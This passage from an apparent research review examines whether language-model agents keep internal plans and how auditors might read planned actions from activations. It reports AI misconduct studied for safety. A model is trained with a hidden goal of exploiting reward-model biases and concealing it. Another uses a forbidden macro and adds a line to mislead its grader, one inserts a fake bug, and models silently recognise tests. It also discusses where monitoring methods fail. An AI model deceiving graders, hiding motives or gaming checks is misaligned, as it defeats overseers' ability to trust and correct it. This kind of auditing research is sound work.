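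The crossing could also occur without a plan. The activations from before the reasoning gave a better map, and a decoder can predict some routes from the rough positions of the agent and the goal. If the goal is five cells to the right with nothing in between, the two positions determine all five moves. A decoder given only those positions would therefore be a better baseline than random guessing. The numbers are also small, since 7.3% of the 300 test routes is about 22.

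The design also rules out a plan that lasts from one move to the next. Each prompt contained only the current grid, without the earlier moves or reasoning, so the model chose each move without access to anything it had computed for earlier ones. At best, the decoded sequence predicts moves that the model will work out again later.

Preliminary patching experiments did not show that the model used the decoded information. The researchers replaced activations with those from grids where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, so that a different move was correct. Replacing one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing every layer at once could change it, but doing this at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model another grid.

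### Replaying a run without its plan

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, studied agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation with tasks much like the mug example. Before its second action, each agent had to write a step-by-step plan, which stayed in its context for the rest of the task.

Their method, replay pairing, compares two versions of the same run:

1. The agent carries out the task with the request for a plan and its reply in the history. The researchers record the activation at the last token before each action.
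2. They replay the same thoughts, actions and observations without the request and reply, and record the activation at the same points. They ignore what the model would have done next in this version.

At each layer, the plan-exchange contrast is

contrast = 1 − cos(h_with, h_without)

where h_with and h_without are the activations from the two versions. The contrast is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. It was essentially zero before the plan, as it should be, because the histories were still identical.

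In Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast over 15 layers and 80 tasks was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068. The larger model's drop was similar for all six task types and for short and long plans.

This doesn't show that the model forgot the plan after one action. Mehta and Datta point out that the two histories differ in length, token positions and conversational structure as well as in content. At the first action, the plan is the most recent text in one history and missing from the other. By the second, both histories end with the same action and observation, so the activations should become more alike even if the exchange had been about something else. Replacing the plan with a shuffled plan or filler of the same length would show how much its content matters.

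The agent's written thoughts are another confound. They can repeat parts of the plan, and the replay includes them, so the version without the plan may still contain some of it. The contrast could then fall because the plan has spread into later text. Removing the thoughts from only one history introduces another difference between the two. When the researchers did this with a reasoning model based on Llama, the two versions already differed before the plan appeared.

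In Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before each action, the contrast instead grew, reaching about 0.13 by the last actions measured. Mehta and Datta treat this result as exploratory, since it covers only 15 tasks and the runs were longer. The final value is close to where Llama-3.1-70B had fallen by its second action, so the two models may differ less than their trends suggest. However, the same cosine distance can mean different things in different models.

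Across 31 runs in which the agent strayed from its plan, the contrast fell below 0.05 on average about four and a half steps before the first departure. But the contrast fell early in Llama runs generally, so the drop would be a useful warning only if the contrast stayed higher when agents kept to their plans. The analysis doesn't include that comparison.

### Keeping only the plan

Long tasks can exceed the amount of text a model can process, so agent software often summarises or drops older messages. In a separate test, Mehta and Datta had Llama-3.1-70B attempt 30 ALFWorld tasks five times under each of four policies:

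| What stayed in the context | Successful runs out of 150 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| System message and four latest messages ("naive eviction") | 33 | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 31 | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 37 | 24.7% |

The drop from 56.7% to 22.0% can't be attributed to losing the plan, because naive eviction also removes earlier actions and observations. Without a record of which cupboards it has searched, an agent may search them again even if it still has its plan. The amount of text also differed between policies. The researchers no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they could not calculate the uncertainty in these rates.

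Restoring the plan alone didn't help, so the plan was not enough to replace the missing history. It could still be necessary. To find out, researchers would have to remove only the plan.

Two experiments with longer histories also showed no clear benefit. Repeatedly reinserting the plan changed the number of tasks solved by at most one out of 30. Steering the model at layer 32 along the direction associated with the plan raised the success rate from 54.7% to 56.0%, well within the margin of error, and stronger steering slightly reduced it.

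### A held plan or a rebuilt one

An agent might form a plan early and keep consulting it, or it might work out each step again from the goal and the text in its context. Both depend on the context, and if the history remains there, the activations at earlier tokens may contain more of a plan than the agent wrote down. The agent holds a plan in this sense if its later actions depend on that earlier plan and not just on the goal and what has happened since.

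The grid experiments show that an agent can do well by rebuilding its plan from the current state at each step. GPT-OSS-20B had no memory of its earlier moves, yet it always succeeded in a version where it had to fetch a key, open a door and then reach the goal. It struggled when the researchers hid most of the grid, even though they gave it a record of its past moves. It walked back and forth and entered known dead ends, and its reasoning was almost entirely about the next step. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, made similar mistakes. These observations are informal, but they are what one would expect if the models mostly reasoned from the present state.

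Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested how much GPT-OSS-20B's moves depend on its written reasoning. They combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move, then made the model choose immediately. On average, it gave the move associated with the reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move associated with the grid 13% to 17%. Changing activations had much less effect. Steering towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as steering in a random direction. Replacing the activations at the last 12 reasoning tokens worked in at most 20.8% of cases at any layer.

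The written text therefore strongly influences the next move, although the model can settle on a move before the text states it. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at different points, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the text also announced a decision, it did so a median of 523 tokens later. This experiment shows such early choices only for single moves.

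Agents also often depart from plans that are still in their context. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then act on it one step at a time. On ALFWorld, the models carried out every step in the declared order in only 22% to 27% of runs, even though the scoring allowed extra actions between steps.

The models followed longer plans less often, partly because each extra step is another chance to depart from the plan. Gemma-4-26B followed 49.6% of plans with four or five steps and 4.8% of those with six or seven. If every step carried the same independent risk of departure, it would have followed about 36% of the longer plans. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 36.7% to 21.4%, close to what that assumption predicts. Some departures are sensible, since an agent that finds the mug in an unexpected place should change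 its plan.

When Oota and colleagues used software to enforce the structure of a plan, success on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92%. But the approach that worked best there ran several plans and chose the most promising result, so the extra attempts may explain much of the gain.

The idea that agents rebuild their plans from the context explains more of these results than the idea that they keep a lasting internal plan, but the context can include a written plan that the agent rereads. To test directly whether an agent uses its written plan, researchers could give it a task with two equally suitable mugs, let it write a plan, change which mug the plan names, and remove any later mention of the choice. If the agent went to the newly named mug several actions later, that would show it was consulting the plan. Patching the activations at the plan's tokens could then show where the model stores that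 choice.

### Looking for subgoals

Even a perfectly decoded sequence of actions would not show that an agent represents subgoals. The six actions in the mug example form the same list whether or not the agent groups the first four under "heat the mug".

The grids with a key and a door come closer to testing for hierarchy, because fetching the key is a subgoal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, GPT-OSS-20B collected the key in 17% of runs, compared with 100% when it needed the key. In its behaviour, at least, the model mostly pursued the subgoal only when the goal required it. But a model that recalculated the shortest route at every step would behave in much the same way, and the researchers did not probe GPT-OSS-20B's activations for the subgoal.

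Okcu and colleagues probed activations in such a grid for whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. On new states, the probes were right 100% of the time before the reasoning and about 89% after it. However, the prompt includes whether the agent has the key, and the grid gives evidence about the door. The probes also detect what the agent has already done, which in this task nearly determines what it should do next. To separate progress from the current subgoal, researchers would need situations where an agent with the same progress could pursue either of two subgoals.

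Other recent studies of agents measure different things. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) asks models to name the next subgoal in ALFWorld, which tests what they can report. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) examines links between actions, which can exist even when the actions don't belong to a shared subgoal.

Silva and colleagues found that probes on coding agents could predict, better than chance, whether the program would pass its tests up to about 25 steps later. They call this a latent programming horizon. But the median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the program may often have been unchanged 25 steps later. In that case, the probes could have succeeded by detecting whether the current program was correct. Even if the probes were forecasting the result, they would not reveal the subgoals leading to it.

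The most direct evidence that networks represent subgoals comes from small networks that are not language models. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained transformers to predict the moves of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Although the training data did not label goals or subgoals, linear probes could identify the current subgoal from the activations. The probes became more accurate as the agent's moves revealed where it was heading.

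For each subgoal, the researchers then learned a matrix U that changed an activation h near the middle of the network to h + Uh, while keeping the network's own weights fixed. Switching on these matrices in the right order let the network complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders it had not seen in training. Each matrix worked with different arrangements of walls and locations, so it controlled the subgoal while the network still determined the individual moves.

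This is good causal evidence that the network separates subgoals from actions. It doesn't show that the network holds a whole plan, because the researchers chose which matrix to use at each step. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on a pretrained language model. For the household agent, the test would involve learning a "heat" and a "cool" intervention in some kitchens and trying them in new ones. The agent should then find the microwave or the fridge by itself and still put the mug on the table.

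## Auditing planned actions from activations

Nobody has yet shown that a general language model holds a nested plan for a long task, but knowing one part of a plan can be enough for an auditor to stop a harmful action. Several methods published in 2026 try to read such parts from activations, either by turning the activations into words or by using them to predict a property of the agent's next step.

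### The auditor's four needs

Suppose an agent is moving a company's backups to a new server. It has to copy the backups, verify the copy, and delete the old backups only after the copy is verified. To judge the agent's plan, an auditor needs to know four things:

- **Action:** what the agent will do (delete the old backups).
- **Condition:** what has to be true first (the copy has passed verification).
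- **Order:** which steps come before and after (verify, then delete).
- **Goal:** what the action is for (moving the backups to the new server).

A method might correctly report that the agent's activations contain the concepts "copy", "verify", "delete" and "backups". At least three plans fit that list:

| Plan | If the copy is sound | If the copy is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verify, then delete only if the copy passes | One good set remains | The old backups remain |
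| Verify, then delete whatever the result | One good set remains | No good backups remain |
| Delete, then verify | One good set remains | No good backups remain |

The second plan has the right order but omits the condition. All three plans succeed when the copy is sound, so most trial runs would not reveal the difference.

An agent's goal affects how it responds when something unexpected happens. If the new server runs out of space halfway through, an agent trying to move the backups should stop, but one trying to free up space on the old server might delete them anyway.

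### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record the activation h at one token, at a middle or late layer.
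2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for explanations that lead to accurate estimates:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reconstructor learns to estimate the activation more closely from the explanations. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the estimates are no better than the average activation and 1 if they are perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

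This reward doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary passages, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction, which suggests that the information is in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code.

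Unlike PRISM, which learned from reference lists of instructions, this method needs no correct answers, so it can report things that no researcher thought to ask about. However, its reward may do little to train the verbaliser to describe conditions and order accurately. If changing "after" to "before" in an explanation hardly changes ĥ, the reward barely favours the right word. The researchers could test this by swapping the words and measuring the reconstruction again.

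One of their experiments comes close to testing a relation between concepts. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system message showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed something the model used to choose its answer. But a general idea of punishment might have had the same effect, even if the activation didn't connect punishment to even numbers. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt.

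### A hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method by auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which was to please the reward models that score responses during training. Its training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model had learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal the reason.

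An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then investigated the model. It succeeded if it worked out that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without an autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting activations.

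This is an improvement, though the auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The autoencoder mainly helped it connect odd behaviours to a goal and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours it found. The choice of layer also mattered, as autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have recalled the invented study from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also think that training the autoencoder drew out knowledge the model already had. An auditor looking for a motive can use that knowledge whether it came from the activation or the verbaliser's weights. But predicting the next action depends more on what a particular activation contained, and knowledge that may have come from the weights is weaker evidence of that.

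### Audits before release

Anthropic also used autoencoders to examine two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, before releasing them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoders' explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began. This clue led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

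In another case, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True` to its script. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead the grader, though the model's written output never mentioned one.

The timing of an explanation can help distinguish a plan from a reaction. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers think the model registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

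The autoencoders also found signs that a model had recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic reports these signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, 26% of runs on a standard set of software problems, and below 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers counted a run if the explanation for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens showed these signs, so the percentages can be used to compare situations but don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test.

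### Invented details

The explanations often contain false statements about the text the model has read. One described a prompt as including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in it. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about specific details, and that statements recurring at several nearby tokens were more reliable. They therefore look for repeated themes and check them with other methods. This works reasonably well for a broad goal, but a condition such as "only after the copy is verified" is a detail, so an error in it would be harder to catch. An auditor also has no text to check a claim about a plan against, as they would for a claim about the prompt.

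The method can also miss what a model states outright. In a test that tempts a model to blackmail an engineer, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Opus 4.6's written output than in the explanations. Even tokens next to the written suspicion produced explanations that didn't mention it.

Explaining one activation takes about 500 tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor of a long task would therefore have to choose which tokens to explain, and could miss the point at which the agent settled on the deletion.

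### Asking about an activation

Other methods let an auditor ask a specific question, such as "Will the agent wait for verification?" LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations using examples where the source text supplies the answer. Activation Oracles add earlier training in recovering text from activations. Predictive Concept Decoders first reduce the activation to a small set of learned concepts and answer from those, which makes the answers easier to trace. In the backup example, a set containing "delete" and "verify" would help only if it also represented their order. Specific questions can also lead the model toward particular answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles of this kind, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes invented confident explanations. Their training data was narrow, so oracles trained on broader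 data may make fewer such errors.

### Naming concepts with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces a list of words instead of an explanation and costs far less to run. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced it as a refinement of the logit lens, which works poorly in early layers. The new lens first estimates what the later layers would usually do with an activation:

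1. The researchers calculate how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would change the final activations at that token and later ones.
2. They average these effects over 1,000 texts to obtain a matrix J_ℓ.
3. They multiply a new activation by this matrix and convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. The researchers use "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can represent. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations but strongly influences some kinds of reasoning. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, its J-space contained "spider". Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer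 from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

The lens also showed the intermediate results of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Opus 4.5. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 ranked highest at successively later layers, and patching confirmed that the model used them at those layers. This is stronger evidence of step-by-step calculation than earlier studies found in smaller general models. It doesn't establish whether the model followed the expression's tree structure, because a running total from left to right gives the same three numbers. The order of a calculation within one pass also doesn't reveal the order of actions an agent will take later.

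### Warning signs in the J-space

The lens can pick up warning signs before they show in a model's text. When Claude read code containing an error nobody had pointed out, the lens's list of words included "ERROR", according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). In one audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a real bug and decided to insert a fake one. "Fake" appeared in the list as the model wrote the verb "add", before its text contained any hint of deception.

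The same method found signs of a hidden goal in the model trained to please reward models. At the start of the model's responses, even to simple arithmetic questions, the method's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias". These words never appeared for a version of the model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens did not find them.

However, a word on the list doesn't mean that the model will act on it. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5's J-space contained "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" just before its response, yet the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared, and when the researchers removed the directions for words like these two, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test therefore helped prevent blackmail in some runs, but in most runs the model declined even without it.

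### Why single words break up a plan

The lens has a direction for each token in the vocabulary, so a concept that needs several tokens appears in pieces. For example, "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to recognise that they belong together. The researchers have extended the lens to longer phrases but expect the extension to need further work.

Phrases alone would not solve the problem, because the result would still be a flat list. The researchers point out that finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate. Likewise, all three backup plans could produce the same list of "copy", "verify" and "delete".

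Telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept appear in the J-space less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than when the prompt did not mention it. "Delete" might therefore appear because the agent intends to delete the backups or because its instructions forbid deleting them.

Context can also change what a word means. In a test similar to the one with the rigged sum, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to the system message, which described tool calls as private. An auditor who saw only the list might have taken "hiding" as evidence of planned deception.

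A long plan may not fit in the J-space at once. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, its J-space held only about six of them at any point. A later step could therefore be missing from the J-space readout even if the agent will still carry it out, for example by rereading its instructions. The researchers also warn that well-practised behaviour may not pass through the J-space at all. Tom McGrath, chief scientist at the interpretability company Goodfire, described the lens as "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts*.

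### Predicting tool calls

An agent's most consequential actions are usually tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as send an email or run a command. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained two linear probes to read activations just before each step. One predicts whether the step requires a tool, and the other classifies required calls as low, medium or high risk. Looking something up is low risk, creating a file is medium, and sending a message or running a system command is high.

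The researchers averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens and used sparse autoencoders to break them into features a person can inspect. They also trained probes directly on the activations. The table gives each probe's accuracy on new steps from the same dataset.

| Prediction | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool required, from features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool required, from raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
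| Level of risk, from features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Level of risk, from raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Level of risk, always guessing "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

Accuracy for risk is high, but always guessing "low" is nearly as accurate as the feature-based probe. (The last row uses that probe's test steps.) The high-risk calls matter most to an auditor. In GPT-OSS-20B, the feature-based probe identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and labelled 17 of the other 20 low risk.

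The first probe's labels come from the next action in a reference solution, so it doesn't quite predict what the agent will do. When GPT-OSS-20B chose its own actions, it failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one. The probe classified about three-quarters of these steps as needing a tool. That makes it a promising way to catch omitted tool calls, but in those cases it would have been wrong as a forecast of the model's next action.

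The risk levels come mostly from the names of the tools. A system command that deletes the backups is high risk whether or not the copy has passed verification. The probe could therefore prompt an auditor to check the condition, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had met it. The probe also transferred poorly to a different benchmark, where its ratings matched the labels less than half the time. In one stock-trading example, it rated all five steps as high risk, including a request to view account information.

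### When the visible text is enough

An agent has to write out a tool call before software can run it, so an operator can hold the call and read it first. Reading activations is therefore only worthwhile if it gives an earlier warning or reveals something the text doesn't.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) makes a similar comparison for answers to logic problems. When models wrote out their conclusions, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted whether it was correct at least as well as probes did. With labels based on keywords, the AUC was 0.870 for the visible features and 0.856 for the probes. With stricter labels from two stronger models, the AUC for a model with 4 billion parameters was 0.947 for the visible features and 0.818 for the probes. The visible features did well because the models often failed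 by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Even before the answer began, four measures of the problem's difficulty predicted correctness better than every probe.

Probes did much better when the model's answers were uninformative. Qwen3-0.6B had to decide whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "yes" every time, although half were false. A probe distinguished true conclusions from false ones with an AUC of 0.964, but comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887. Most of the information was therefore present in the output scores, but a strong bias towards "yes" kept it from affecting the answers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over these scores was only 0.008.

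These results concern the correctness of answers, not planned actions, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. But the results do suggest two baselines that Tatsat and Shater didn't include: a predictor that uses only the text so far, and the model's own probability of starting a tool call.

Ordinary software could block the deletion of the backups until the log shows that the copy passed verification. This enforces both the condition and the order without access to activations, provided someone has anticipated the danger. The software can't reveal that an agent intends to delete the backups ten steps later, or why.

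### How the methods compare

| Method | Action | Condition | Order | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoders | Sometimes, in outline | Possible but unproven | Possible but unproven | Sometimes |
| Jacobian lens | Related words | No | No | Hints |
| Tool-call probes | Whether the next step needs a tool, and its risk | No | No | No |
| Written reasoning | If the model writes it | If the model writes it | If the model writes it | If the model writes it |

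Question-answering methods could in principle address all four needs, but like the autoencoders, they may produce fluent sentences that are wrong.

Written reasoning is the best place to start. A sentence such as "I'll delete the old backups once the copy passes, to complete the move" covers all four needs and can be read without special tools. GPT-OSS-20B's moves in the grid experiments also depended heavily on its written reasoning. But agents often depart from the plans they write, and a written plan may soon have less effect on their activations. Agents may also leave the part that matters out of their reasoning, as Mythos Preview did when it used the forbidden macro.

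Activation methods are most useful for finding what the written reasoning omits. If the lens shows "fake" or an autoencoder's output repeatedly mentions a grader, an auditor has reason to look more closely. Neither result establishes what the agent will do, and if either method finds no such signs, that is not evidence that the plan is safe.

None of these studies tested whether a method can recover the order of two planned actions. Four versions of the backup instruction would make a suitable test:

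| Instruction | First action |
|---|---|
| Delete the backups after you verify the copy | Verify |
| Delete the backups before you verify the copy | Delete |
| After you delete the backups, verify the copy | Delete |
| Before you delete the backups, verify the copy | Verify |

All four instructions mention the deletion first, and each order of actions is expressed once with "before" and once with "after". A list of concepts would therefore not reveal the order, even if it included those two words. An autoencoder would have to produce an explanation with the correct order from an activation recorded after the instruction but before either action. Researchers could then reverse the order in the explanation, convert the edit into a steering vector as they did with "reward" and "penalty", and check whether the agent did the other action first.
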